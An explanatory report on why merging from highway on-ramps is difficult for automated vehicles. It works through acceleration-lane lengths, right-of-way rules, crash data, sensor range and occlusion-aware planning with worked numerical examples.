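# Why merging from a highway on-ramp is hard for automated vehicles in mixed traffic

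## What does a vehicle have to do to join a highway?

An on-ramp is a one-way road that carries vehicles from a local street or another highway to the mainline, the highway's through lanes. Most on-ramps end in an acceleration lane, an extra lane beside the mainline where an entering vehicle gains speed and must merge before the lane ends. Some ramps instead continue as a permanent new lane, so vehicles don't have to merge. Merging is routine for human drivers, but it is among the harder parts of highway travel for an automated vehicle, because a slow vehicle has a few seconds to find a place among faster ones, which have the right of way.

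### One merge from start to finish

In this report's reference merge, a car leaves a curved ramp at 50 km/h and has to join a mainline where traffic moves at 100 km/h. The car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², a firm but ordinary rate for a passenger car, and the nearest mainline lane carries 1,800 vehicles per hour. Later sections reuse these numbers.

A ramp's curve usually limits speed, so most of the acceleration has to wait until the road straightens. The driver or automated system also needs to see the mainline, which may not be visible until late in the ramp. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment with 96 participants, people on the ramp could first see approaching mainline vehicles about 150 m before the two roads ran parallel, which gave them seven or eight seconds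 at the speeds tested. Real ramps can allow less time. The agency mentions differences in elevation and short ramps from which the main road is hidden. When a barrier, slope, plant or vehicle blocks a driver's or sensor's view, this is called occlusion.

Once in the acceleration lane, the reference car needs a little over nine seconds to get from 50 to 100 km/h. In that time, mainline traffic gains about 64 m on it. The gap the car will join is therefore about 64 m behind it when it starts to accelerate, visible in the mirror or to a rear-facing sensor. Choosing a gap means predicting where several vehicles will be nine seconds later, and the prediction fails if one of them speeds up.

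Matching speed and choosing a gap are hard to separate. A car slightly too far ahead of its gap can accelerate more gently until the gap catches up, while a car too far behind has to accelerate harder, if it has the power. Researchers at the Federal Highway Administration programmed a simulated automated car to handle this in two ways. In one version, the car reached the mainline speed of 88.5 km/h where the lanes became parallel, then slowed down until it could merge at the end of the lane. In the other, a radio message alerted the car to approaching vehicles about 100 m before they came into view. The car had no extra room, but the earlier warning let it adjust its speed on the ramp and reach 88.5 km/h only at the merge point, behind the passing vehicles.

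The vehicle then has to change lanes. The lesson *Joining a motorway*, written for British learner drivers, teaches a routine of mirrors, signal and manoeuvre, with a quick sideways glance if needed to check where the other vehicles are. The merging car controls neither the vehicle it will follow nor the one that will follow it, but it has to keep a safe distance from both at once.

If no gap opens before the acceleration lane ends, the driver can slow down or stop and wait, but both make the next attempt harder. From a standstill, the reference car would need more than 18 seconds to reach 100 km/h, and it would have no acceleration lane left. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a slow vehicle that enters fast traffic can also set off a shockwave, a wave of braking that travels backwards through the lane and reduces the number of vehicles the lane can carry.

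### Headway, gap and time to collision

Headway is the time between two successive vehicles in a lane passing the same point. At 1,800 vehicles per hour, the average headway is two seconds. A gap is the space between two successive mainline vehicles into which a vehicle may merge. At 100 km/h, a two-second headway puts the front bumpers 56 m apart, which leaves a gap of about 51 m after subtracting a five-metre car. Another five-metre car merging into the middle of that gap would have about 23 m, or 0.8 seconds, both in front and behind. That is tight, and whether a given driver or system would merge there depends on its critical gap, the smallest gap it will accept. Real headways also vary widely, so the lane offers some gaps much longer than 51 m and many that are shorter.

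Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. It gives the time until they touch if neither changes speed. If the reference car moves over while still at 50 km/h, 50 m ahead of a mainline car doing 100 km/h, the distance closes at 13.9 m/s and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds, so the mainline driver must brake at once. At 90 km/h the same move leaves 18 seconds. At equal speeds there is no time to collision, however small the distance, so it is a poor safety measure on its own. It would not flag any danger between two cars travelling five metres apart at a steady 100 km/h.

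### Who does the driving, and how vehicles cooperate

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for merging. At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, and alerts a human to take over when those conditions no longer hold. A Level 4 system also drives only within set conditions, but it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if nobody takes over.

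Driver-supervised Level 2 systems now on sale, including Tesla's, merge from on-ramps, so the Federal Highway Administration's position that merging requires at least Level 3 is out of date. The level is better understood as describing who is responsible when the merge goes wrong. If a Level 3 system disengages halfway along the acceleration lane, the driver has perhaps four or five seconds to take over and resolve the situation. A Level 4 system can fall back on stopping, but the end of an acceleration lane is a bad place to stop, and stopping there is often illegal.

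The merge takes place in mixed traffic, where human-driven, automated, connected and unconnected vehicles share the road. A connected vehicle exchanges messages by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment, and a human may be driving it. An automated vehicle may have no radio link and rely entirely on its own sensors.

Vehicles can cooperate with or without radio. In implicit cooperation, a driver or system makes room or shows intent only through the vehicle's motion, as when a mainline driver slows and a gap opens ahead. In explicit cooperation, vehicles exchange messages to agree on who goes first. The Federal Highway Administration describes how this could work at a ramp. The entering vehicle would announce that it will merge, mainline vehicles would slow slightly to make a gap, and the entering vehicle would keep accelerating into it. Implicit cooperation works with any vehicle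 on the road, but it can be misread, since a car that slows may be yielding or slowing for another reason.

### Who has to yield

The law in most places is brief and gives priority to traffic already on the highway. The German road traffic regulations, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry) publishes, state in one sentence that traffic on the through carriageway has priority. They also forbid stopping on an acceleration lane. However, anyone who has priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires, and other road users may rely on this only once they have reached an understanding with the person giving way. For a human, that might mean a wave or a flash of the headlights. It is much less clear what would count as an understanding for a driverless car that detects a truck slowing down and has to decide whether the truck driver intends to give way.

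In Germany, mainline vehicles have priority even in stop-and-go traffic, according to a 2018 entry in *Urteile zu Vorfahrt*, a list of rulings on the legal website Rechtsindex. But that priority lapsed in an appeal case reported by Auto-Medienportal, a motoring news service. A truck driver in the right-hand lane had overlooked a car that had just joined the autobahn, and hit it. The car's driver contested a 110-euro fine for ignoring the mainline's priority. The judges sided with the car's driver because priority presupposes a minimum of traffic flow, and the traffic had almost come to a halt. An automated vehicle that follows German law therefore needs some estimate of whether the mainline is still flowing, as well as a rule about who goes first.

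The British rule is similar but worded less strictly. Under *Motorways (253 to 274)*, a chapter of The Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users, a joining driver "should" give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed to fit into the left-hand lane. The Code reserves "MUST" for legal requirements, such as the ban on stopping on a slip road (the British term for a ramp) except in an emergency or on official instruction. The driving lesson quoted earlier also allows stopping at the end of the slip road when drivers are queuing to join slow-moving traffic.

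Most US states also require the entering driver to yield to traffic in the highway lane. Road authorities in some of these states, such as Minnesota and Missouri, encourage the zipper merge, in which vehicles from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. This generally doesn't change the law, so the entering driver still has to yield, and drivers already in the highway lane usually don't have to let anyone in.

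Merging in busy traffic depends heavily on favours that the law doesn't require. The motoring magazine What Car?'s *Who has right of way at slip roads?* advises drivers already on the motorway to look well ahead and move over a lane for joining traffic if this forces nobody else to change speed or position. It advises against braking for a slip road, since that can be dangerous. A later section covers how drivers negotiate these favours. An automated vehicle can't count on a favour, but if it never accepts one, it may wait at the end of the ramp for a long time.

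### How many crashes

Improper lane changes and merges are involved in 240,000 to 610,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States, according to the most commonly cited figure. The Federal Highway Administration repeated this figure in 2025, but it comes from 2009 work by Fitch and colleagues. Most of the lane changes and merges it covers presumably happen away from ramps.

Newer counts don't isolate the on-ramp merge. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the US road safety regulator's yearly compilation, lists 556,309 vehicles that were merging or changing lanes just before a crash involving one or two vehicles, or 5.7 percent of all vehicles in such crashes. The table counts vehicles, not crashes, and leaves out crashes of three or more vehicles, so it can't be compared directly with the older range, but it gives no reason to think the problem has shrunk. Of the merging or lane-changing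 vehicles, 838 were in fatal crashes, or about 15 in every 10,000, compared with about 50 in every 10,000 for all vehicles in the table. About 85 percent of the merging or lane-changing vehicles were in crashes that damaged only property.

A separate NHTSA table, which sorts vehicles in crashes by road type, counts 321,184 on entrance or exit ramps in 2023, including 913 in fatal crashes. Ramps are closer to where merging happens, but the count includes crashes that don't involve merging, such as cars that leave the road on an exit curve or run into a queue at the bottom of the ramp. It probably also misses collisions on the mainline just after a merge. Mental Floss' *These Are the Most Dangerous Highway Ramps Across the U.S*, based on a law firm's compilation of federal data, gives 7,458 fatal crashes related to entrance or exit ramps from 2010 to 2023, or roughly 530 a year, a figure with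 the same defect.

Entrances and exits are first lumped together on the police form. *Relation to Junction*, an Alaska Department of Public Safety help page for officers who code crash reports, puts entrance and exit ramps in one category and acceleration and deceleration lanes in another. An officer who follows it records in that field that a crash happened on a ramp, but not whether the driver was entering or leaving the highway. The national tables don't give a number for merging crashes at US on-ramps, but it is very likely well below the half million that the lane-change figures suggest.

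Merging and changing lanes involve the same sideways movement, which gives federal statisticians some reason to put them in one category, but a merge has a deadline. A driver who wants to overtake on the open highway and finds no gap can stay in the lane at full speed and try again a kilometre later, and loses only a little time. An acceleration lane ends, so giving up means braking, which increases the speed difference that made the merge difficult. Each second of waiting for a better gap also uses up lane that the vehicle may need for accelerating or stopping. Declining most opportunities can keep a cautious lane-change system safe, but a merging system that declines them all ends up stationary beside traffic moving at 100 km/h.

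## How much does a short acceleration lane take away?

On a short acceleration lane, a vehicle merges at a lower speed and its driver has to decide sooner. Both effects follow from the formula for steady acceleration, in which a vehicle speeding up from v₁ to v₂ at a rate a covers a distance of (v₂² − v₁²)/2a. The reference merge, from 13.9 to 27.8 m/s at 1.5 m/s², takes 193 m and 9.3 seconds.

### Speed, room and the last point for stopping

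If the ramp curves right up to the acceleration lane, the car can't speed up earlier. It then reaches about 91 km/h by the end of a 150 m lane and about 80 km/h by the end of a 100 m lane. To reach 100 km/h in 100 m, it would have to accelerate at 2.9 m/s², almost twice the reference rate. Many cars can do that, but few drivers choose to.

A car that merges below highway speed loses room behind it while it catches up. If it merges at 80 km/h and keeps accelerating, it needs another 3.7 seconds to reach 100 km/h, and a mainline car holding a steady 100 km/h gains 10 m on it in that time. This loss equals the square of the speed difference divided by twice the acceleration, so doubling the speed difference quadruples the loss. A car in the middle of the 51 m gap described earlier has 23 m behind it. If it enters at 80 km/h, it ends up with 13 m. If it starts from a standstill at the beginning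 of a 100 m lane, it enters at only about 62 km/h and would lose 36 m, more than the 23 m it has. The driver behind then has to brake or change lanes.

A driver who finds no gap can still stop before the end of the lane if braking starts early enough. From 80 km/h, a car braking at a firm 4 m/s² needs about 62 m. The last point at which the driver can brake is where the distance already covered plus the braking distance equals the lane length L. For a braking rate b, that point is (2bL − v₁²)/(2(a + b)) from the start of the lane. In a 100 m lane, the reference car reaches it after 55 m and 3.4 seconds, at 68 km/h. If a second passes between the decision and the braking, the driver must decide by 42 m, which the car reaches after 2.7 seconds.

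| Lane length | Speed at the end, entering at 50 km/h | Last point for stopping | Time to reach that point | Speed at the end, from a standstill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 80 km/h | 55 m | 3.4 s | 62 km/h |
| 150 m | 91 km/h | 92 m | 5.2 s | 76 km/h |
| 193 m | 100 km/h | 123 m | 6.5 s | 87 km/h |
| 290 m | 100 km/h | 193 m | 9.3 s | 100 km/h |

Once the car is too close to the end of the lane to stop, it has to merge or run on into the taper, where the lane narrows to nothing, and onto the shoulder if there is one. An automated vehicle that must always be able to stop within a 100 m lane can't exceed 68 km/h there, and most gaps are harder to enter at that low speed. A 193 m lane is long enough for the reference car to reach 100 km/h but not to stop afterwards. It needs about 290 m to do both.

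### How US engineers set the length

US ramp designs generally follow the Green Book, the design policy of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). Under the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) guidance *Ramp Terminal Design*, designers use the longer of two lengths, the distance a car needs to accelerate or the distance a driver needs to find a gap, which is at least 300 ft (91 m). Drivers should be within 5 mph (8 km/h) of the mainline's operating speed when they join it. Where the ramp and the mainline together carry close to 4,600 vehicles per hour, TxDOT considers at least 1,200 ft (366 m) desirable, not counting the taper.

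The acceleration distances come from an AASHTO table, which Tian, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Queue Storage and Acceleration Lane Length Design at Metered On-ramps in California*, reproduce from the 2011 Green Book. These are some of the minimum lengths for roughly level ramps, converted to metric units:

| Highway design speed | Speed the car should reach | Length after a 48 km/h curve | Length from a stop |
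| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 km/h | 63 km/h | 137 m | 219 m |
| 97 km/h | 76 km/h | 277 m | 366 m |
| 113 km/h | 85 km/h | 411 m | 494 m |

The middle row is closest to the reference merge. According to National Academies guidelines on ramp design speeds, a 48 km/h curve is at the low end of what AASHTO suggests for a 97 km/h highway, and designers generally use speeds this low for loop ramps.

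The car in that row merges at 76 km/h, about 20 km/h below the highway's design speed, because AASHTO sets the merging speed 5 mph below the mainline's average running speed, which is already lower than the design speed. The table also assumes slow acceleration. A car that leaves the curve at 42 km/h, as AASHTO assumes, and reaches 76 km/h after 277 m accelerates at only 0.55 m/s², about a third of the reference rate. These figures go back to studies from the 1930s.

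The Green Book assumes a low merging speed, which shortens the lane, and slow acceleration, which lengthens it, so the two assumptions partly cancel out. The reference car would reach 100 km/h in a 277 m lane with 84 m to spare. But *Potential Updates to 2004 Green Book's Acceleration Lengths for Entrance Terminals* (Fitzpatrick and Zimmerman, 2007) used more realistic speeds and newer acceleration rates and calculated longer lanes than the Green Book's. At its recommended average rate of 0.76 m/s², the reference merge would take 380 m.

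The National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (NCHRP Report 730, 2012) came to the opposite conclusion, that the Green Book lengths are conservative and designers could cut them by 15 percent where gaps are plentiful and space is short. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how fast a car should be going when it merges. If 76 km/h is enough, the lanes are longer than most cars need, but if a car should match traffic at 100 km/h, they are long enough only for drivers who accelerate briskly. An automated vehicle can accelerate that briskly, since its developers choose the rate.

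### What drivers do on real ramps

For Report 730, researchers parked beside 11 entrance ramps in Kansas, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Texas and tracked 3,225 merging vehicles with laser guns that took about three speed readings a second. They stopped tracking each vehicle when its front tyre crossed into the mainline. They used other instruments to measure the speed of traffic in the nearest mainline lane. Only three of the 11 ramps met the Green Book's minimum length.

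On the eight ramps with acceleration lanes shorter than the minimum length, cars merged at an average of 20 km/h below the speed of mainline traffic, according to the National Academies. On the three that met the minimum, the difference was 10 km/h. Only parallel lanes, which run at full width beside the mainline before they narrow, showed this improvement. Tapered lanes, which narrow gradually from the start, did not, but only one tapered ramp met the minimum, so the comparison is weak.

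Short lanes explain only part of the slow merging. When mainline traffic was moving faster than 80 km/h, drivers tended to merge near the middle of the lane, well before they had to. With plenty of gaps, many moved over when it suited them and finished accelerating on the mainline. Their acceleration was also modest, with median rates of 0.6 to 1.0 m/s² on fairly level ramps for cars not held up by other vehicles, depending on the speeds involved.

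Length mattered much more when mainline traffic slowed to between 64 and 80 km/h, because gaps were harder to find but drivers were not yet regularly taking turns. On ramps shorter than the minimum length, 67 percent of vehicles merged in the last third of the lane or in the taper, compared with 11 percent on ramps that met the minimum. This comparison includes only 109 vehicles, 19 of them on the longer ramps. Below 64 km/h, about a third of vehicles merged late on both kinds of ramp.

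One of the Pittsburgh ramps, from the William Penn Highway onto Interstate 376, had a lane of only 99 m on a 6 percent climb, where the Green Book called for 310 m. Unimpeded cars entered the lane at an average of 73 km/h and merged at 76 km/h, on a road with a limit of 89 km/h. They could reach these speeds because the curve before the lane was gentle enough to take quickly. The 13 unimpeded trucks slowed slightly, from an average of 60 km/h on entry to 59 km/h at the merge. A 6 percent climb reduces a vehicle's acceleration by about 0.6 m/s², which may be all that a loaded truck has.

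The researchers also checked video for hard braking, swerving and stops at the end of the lane, and found very few cases. All the critical manoeuvres happened at one ramp in slow traffic. Four drivers overtook the vehicle in front on the right shoulder, and one mainline driver moved into the acceleration lane to pass slower traffic. The researchers reviewed only 15 minutes of each two-hour session. That is enough to show that critical manoeuvres were uncommon, but not to estimate how often a rare near-collision occurs.

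### Trucks

AASHTO's table is for passenger cars. In 1965, AASHTO's predecessor acknowledged that trucks and buses need much longer lanes, but considered it unreasonable to build them and expected the public to accept slower entries. The National Academies review later work by Harwood and colleagues, which found that a heavy truck would need about 1.8 times the Green Book length on average.

Tian and colleagues found that heavy trucks accelerate roughly 60 percent as fast as cars. In the reference merge, a truck would therefore accelerate at 0.9 m/s² and need about 320 m and more than 15 seconds to reach 100 km/h. In a 100 m lane, it would reach only 70 km/h.

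In the National Academies' Report 730, trucks were involved in about 10 percent of crashes where ramps meet the mainline, about the same as their share along urban freeways, although crashes seemed more frequent on ramps used by over 1,000 trucks a day. This suggests that merging slowly is not very dangerous in itself. But mainline drivers can see a truck coming and may give it more room than a car, and the count could miss crashes between two other vehicles that brake behind a slow truck.

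### Starting from a stop

Ramp meters make some vehicles start the merge from a standstill. These traffic signals release vehicles a few at a time to keep the mainline flowing. California had 2,802 of them by the end of 2013, more than 60 percent of the US total.

For California's transportation department, Tian and colleagues filmed vehicles at seven metered ramps, using cameras next to cones at known distances along the first 500 ft (152 m) or so after the stop line. At the Mowry Avenue entrance to Interstate 880, the median speed of 395 cars was 70 km/h after 152 m, and the slowest 15 percent were still below 63 km/h. The reference car would reach 77 km/h over the same distance from a standstill, so it accelerates harder than the typical driver, even though most cars at the metered ramps never quite stopped at the line.

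Drivers also adjust their acceleration to the length of the lane. They accelerated harder at a ramp with 145 m in which to accelerate and merge than at one with 1,356 m. Lengthening a lane raises merging speeds by less than the formula predicts because some drivers use the extra distance to accelerate more gently.

Moving the stop line back up the ramp gives vehicles more room to accelerate but leaves less room for the queue, which can then spill back onto local streets. Tian and colleagues recommended designing for the slowest 15 percent of drivers. For cars, this gave lengths 10 percent shorter than the Green Book's, and they allowed lengths 35 percent shorter at existing ramps with too little space. For heavy trucks, they recommended about 1.6 times the Green Book length for cars. On a 97 km/h highway, cars would get about 240 to 330 m and trucks 585 m to reach only the Green Book's 76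 km/h.

Some old roads have on-ramps with a stop sign and almost no acceleration lane. At some entrances to the Arroyo Seco Parkway, which opened in 1940 between Los Angeles and Pasadena, drivers still wait at a stop sign and then turn almost straight into the nearest lane, where the limit is 55 mph (89 km/h). At 1.5 m/s², a car takes 16 seconds to reach that speed, and a mainline car at a steady 89 km/h gains about 200 m on it in that time. Accelerating twice as hard halves this to about 100 m. Unless someone on the mainline slows down or changes lanes, the driver at the stop sign has to wait for a gap at least that long, and how long that takes depends on traffic density.

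### Do short lanes cause crashes?

Based on the mechanics, short lanes should lead to more crashes, but there is little direct evidence. The best-known estimate is in the *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a US reference work for predicting how changes to a road affect crashes. For an acceleration lane of length L in miles, measured to the end of the taper, the manual multiplies expected crashes by 1.296 × e^(−2.59L), and crashes that kill or injure someone by 1.576 × e^(−4.55L). Both multipliers equal 1 at the baseline length of 0.1 miles (161 m). According to these formulas, lengthening a lane from 100 to 300 m would cut all crashes by about 28 percent and fatal and injury crashes by about 43 percent.

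Those are large effects, but the manual gives no margin of error for them and lists their variability as unknown. *Modify length of acceleration lane*, an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse, a US database of such multipliers, has no standard error either, and its quality rating is "Cannot Be Rated". The manual's worked example, in which a lane grows from 0.12 to 0.20 miles, is supposed to give the effect on all crashes but mistakenly uses the formula for fatal and injury crashes. The result is a multiplier of 0.69, where the right formula gives about 0.81.

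According to the National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025), the draft second edition replaces the first edition's lists of approved multipliers, including those for interchanges, with chapters on how to select and apply multipliers. This change covers every kind of road feature, so it is little evidence of whether the acceleration-lane formulas were right.

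*Meta-analysis of crash-risk factors in freeway entrance and exit areas* (Papadimitriou and Theofilatos, 2017) found no significant overall effect of ramp length on crash severity, or of the length of deceleration lanes at exits on the number or severity of crashes. Several individual studies had reported significant effects, but the results varied a lot. The meta-analysis didn't pool studies of acceleration-lane length, so it doesn't refute the manual's formulas, but it does show that an effect found in one study can fade when others are added.

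The mixed results probably have several causes. Engineers tend to build long lanes where they expect heavy traffic, and short lanes survive on older roads that often have tight curves and poor views. A study that compares ramps at different sites therefore can't easily separate the effect of lane length from the effects of other differences between the sites. Drivers also compensate for short lanes, by accelerating harder on the ramp side or by making room on the mainline. And if length matters mainly in moderately heavy traffic, as the Report 730 observations suggest, a full year of crash data from a ramp will cover many hours when length made little difference.

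Very short lanes are probably more dangerous, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The case for lengthening a lane is strongest where it is too short for vehicles to get close to mainline speed, especially if many vehicles start from a stop, trucks are common or the ramp climbs. On a 5 to 6 percent climb, the Green Book's factor of 1.9 raises the 277 m in the table above to about 527 m.

Beyond roughly 290 m, extra length gives the reference car more time, one second for every 28 m, but does not increase its speed or its chance of stopping. That time brings few new gaps, because at matched speeds the same gap stays alongside the car. Even if the car drives 10 km/h slower than traffic, at the reference two-second headway the next gap takes 20 seconds to come alongside, and the car covers 500 m in that time. This may help explain why 2006 studies by Hassan and colleagues and by Ahammed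 and colleagues, which the National Academies cite, found that lanes longer than 427 m did not improve merging.

The ramp before the acceleration lane can also help, but only if drivers accelerate on it. TxDOT lets designers count part of the ramp towards the acceleration distance if its curve has a radius of at least 1,000 ft (305 m) and the driver has an unobstructed view of the mainline. The view matters because Hunter and colleagues, whose work the National Academies also reviewed, found that drivers tended not to start accelerating until they could clearly see traffic in the nearest lane. A long, straight ramp behind a wall or an embankment may therefore give drivers much less room to accelerate than its full length.

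## How far must a merging vehicle see, and what blocks its view?

Drivers on a ramp wait to speed up until they can see the mainline traffic, and an automated system has the same reason to wait. How long it waits depends on what blocks its view of the mainline and where that obstacle ends.

### What hides the mainline

Suppose a barrier separates the two roads up to the start of the acceleration lane, and the merging car and the nearest mainline cars are equally far from the barrier's line, on opposite sides. The merging car can then see back along the nearest mainline lane twice as far as it has travelled past the end of the barrier. After 20 m, its sensors can see 40 m back. After 55 m of a 100 m acceleration lane, the reference car reaches the last point from which it can stop before the lane ends, and it can see 110 m back.

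The view opens this slowly because the ramp meets the mainline at a shallow angle, so the line of sight runs along the barrier instead of across it. At a right-angled junction, a driver can see most of the road by creeping forward a metre or two. The shallow angle also puts approaching mainline traffic almost directly behind the merging vehicle. A car 100 m back in the next lane is only two degrees from straight behind, where a headrest or the trailer of an articulated truck can block the view.

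Differences in height have a similar effect. If a ramp climbs to an elevated highway with a 0.9 m parapet, again midway between the two cars, a driver whose eyes are 1.1 m above the ramp can see the roof of an ordinary car on the highway only once the ramp is within about 0.75 m of the mainline's height. On a 5 percent climb, that is the last 15 m, or about one second at 50 km/h. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect the car over the parapet only for the last 33 m, even when mounted on a roof 2 m above the ramp.

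Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway has continuous curves, short merging sections and ramps at a different height from the main road, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Ishihara, Yuasa and colleagues (2023) point out that a ramp can have both a poor view and a short acceleration lane in *高速道路における自動運転の早期実現に向けた取組*, a Japanese report on automated highway driving. A vehicle on such a ramp can't make all its speed and position adjustments in the acceleration lane, so it needs traffic data while it is still on the ramp.

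Vegetation is harder to plan for than a wall because it can block a view in June that was clear in winter. A map that records only walls and slopes won't show this change.

A truck in the nearest lane can hide traffic even where the road is open. If a 16 m truck is 30 m behind a car in the acceleration lane, it blocks the car's view of the second lane from about 44 to 143 m back, assuming lanes 3.5 m wide. A car overtaking in the second lane at 40 km/h more than the merging car stays hidden for about nine seconds. The merging driver may see a comfortable gap ahead of the truck and move into it just as the overtaking car pulls back into the nearest lane. The truck also hides the cars directly behind it, but these matter less because they can't reach the merging car without passing the truck.

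### How far back the view has to reach

During the 9.3 seconds of the reference acceleration, a mainline car at 100 km/h gains 64 m on the merging car, one at 130 km/h gains about 141 m, and one at 200 km/h gains about 322 m. Driving at 200 km/h is legal on the parts of the German autobahn that have no speed limit.

Those distances leave no gap between the faster car and the merging car's rear bumper, so a safe merge needs a longer distance. The table assumes that the merging car moves over at 100 km/h, and that a faster driver behind it starts braking 1.5 seconds later at a moderate 2 m/s² and ends up one second (28 m) behind.

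| Speed of the mainline car | Gain during the acceleration | View needed when the acceleration starts | View needed at the last point for stopping in a 193 m lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 km/h | 64 m | 92 m | 33 m |
| 130 km/h | 141 m | 199 m | 86 m |
| 200 km/h | 322 m | 584 m | 344 m |

The distances in the last column are shorter because the merging car has by then been accelerating for 6.5 seconds and needs only 2.7 more. A vehicle with a short view can therefore start to accelerate and decide late whether to merge, but it can then do little except accept or refuse the gap beside it. To choose among several gaps and adjust its speed on the ramp to meet one, it must see farther.

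At 200 km/h, the margin accounts for about 262 m of the 584 m. A driver closing at 100 km/h needs about 235 m to react and slow down at that moderate rate, and less with harder braking. An automated vehicle that assumes drivers will brake harder will merge more often, but it will force some of them to brake hard.

### What the vehicle's own sensors cover

Manufacturers tend to publish the forward range of their sensors more readily than the rearward range. Tesla, whose driver-assistance system relies on cameras, has listed 250 m for its longest-range forward camera and 100 m for its rear-facing side cameras. Radars in a car's rear corners are used mostly for blind-spot and lane-change warnings, and commonly reach around 100 m. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives a range of up to 500 m in all directions for its sixth-generation vehicle.

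A 100 m rearward view is just enough for the reference merge with mainline traffic at 100 km/h. If the approaching car is travelling at 130 km/h, 100 m is only half of what the merging vehicle needs at the start of the acceleration, though it is enough for the late decision. A 500 m view covers every case in the table except the 200 km/h car at the start of the acceleration, provided that nothing, such as a noise barrier, blocks it.

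Detecting a distant car is also easier than measuring its speed and lane. A mainline car 200 m away is about half a degree wide. On a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels across 60 degrees, its image is 11 pixels wide. If the distance shrinks at 30 km/h, the image grows by about half a pixel in a second. Radar measures closing speed directly, but a lane at 200 m is only one degree wide, so a radar with coarse angular resolution can't easily tell which lane the car is in. A system that gets the lane wrong may refuse a good gap or merge into an occupied one.

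*自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について*, an early 2026 report by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), covers linking automated vehicles to road equipment. Its diagram of a merge marks three mainline vehicles that an automated truck cannot detect when it reaches the start of the merging section, including the two most likely to be in its way.

### Planning around a vehicle that may not exist

The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, has to make assumptions about areas the sensors can't see. It often assumes that a vehicle, called a phantom vehicle, is just beyond the edge of view in every lane from which one could come. It gives the phantom a top speed and computes its reachable set, all the positions it could occupy at each future moment.

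A merging car travelling at 60 km/h that can see 60 m back must allow for a phantom at the edge of its view doing up to 130 km/h. The phantom could be 21 m behind after two seconds and touching the car after 3.1 seconds. Any plan that keeps the merging car in the phantom's lane at 60 km/h for longer than three seconds therefore fails the check.

The planner then looks for a path that stays clear of the reachable set or leaves room to stop before entering it. The vehicle follows this path for a fraction of a second, then the planner repeats the calculation with a new view. As the view opens, the planner places the phantom farther back. Some planners also track hidden areas over time. If the sensors saw an empty stretch of road a second ago, a car can be there now only if it has driven in since, which rules out many positions.

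Many planners also prepare two plans at once, one that continues in case the road is empty and one that brakes. Both begin with the same movement, so the vehicle can postpone the choice until it sees more. At an on-ramp, it can postpone the choice only until the last point from which it can still stop.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) simulated a car turning from a side road onto a road with a limit of about 50 km/h. A container hid traffic on the main road until the car was about 2 m from the lane. A planner that ignored possible hidden traffic held its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw a car coming and braked as hard as it could, but too late. A planner that assumed a phantom vehicle in the hidden area slowed early and stopped. Even when the main road was empty, this second planner had to slow to about 2.4 m/s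 (9 km/h) before it could see far enough to continue.

*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) describes a simulation closer to the case of the truck in the nearest lane. A car had to use the opposite lane of a two-lane road to pass a stopped vehicle, and waited for an oncoming vehicle to go by. With a planner that ignored hidden traffic, the car then pulled out and collided with another vehicle. With a planner that treated possible hidden vehicles exactly like visible ones, it completed the manoeuvre.

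Recent work aims for the same safety with less slowing. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, turn the phantom's reachable set into a speed limit that changes with the view. They then optimise an exploratory trajectory and a fallback together. They tested this in simulation and with a real vehicle at intersections with blocked views. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) also accounts for what the car will be able to see from later positions. It tests its planner on a stationary car hidden behind a crest. The planner revised its plan every 0.2 seconds, looked 5 seconds ahead and always kept full braking available after one cycle's delay. It stopped in time, while a version that ignored hidden objects did not.

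Those scenes are junctions, a crest and a two-lane road, not highway on-ramps, and the difference matters for both planning time and speed. Five seconds of planning covers a stop behind a crest, but only about half of the reference acceleration. Slowing to 9 km/h delays a car at a town junction by a few seconds, but on a ramp the car loses the speed it needs to merge.

### Why caution slows the merge

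For a merging car that keeps accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the distance it loses while catching up plus the one-second margin gives the view it needs in order to merge safely ahead of an unseen car that holds a steady 100 km/h:

| Merging speed | View needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90 km/h | 30 m |
| 70 km/h | 51 m |
| 50 km/h | 92 m |
| 30 km/h | 154 m |
| From a standstill | 285 m |

A planner that slows down because it can't see far enough therefore needs to see farther than before. Slowing also delays the moment when it can see past an obstruction. In a simulated intersection in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a planner that tracked hidden areas had already braked to 1.5 m/s when a second planner, still at its original speed, was about to detect a hidden car. The cautious planner detected that car one step later because it had not moved as far forward. The delay did no harm at this crossing,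 where the automated car could wait.

A car that waits to merge ends up stopped, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. At the end of a 100 m lane behind the barrier described earlier, it needs to see 285 m back but can see at most 200 m, or 100 m with a typical rearward sensor. The planner therefore can't show that any merge is safe, even when the road is empty.

A merging vehicle can manage with a shorter view if it assumes that the phantom vehicle will brake for it. If the hidden driver brakes at 2 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the view needed falls from 285 to about 161 m from a standstill, and from 92 to about 66 m at 50 km/h. Human drivers make this kind of assumption all the time. An automated vehicle that did so would be relying on a driver who has priority and whom it can't see to let it in. That is hard to reconcile with the German rule that road users may rely on someone giving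 way only after reaching an understanding with them.

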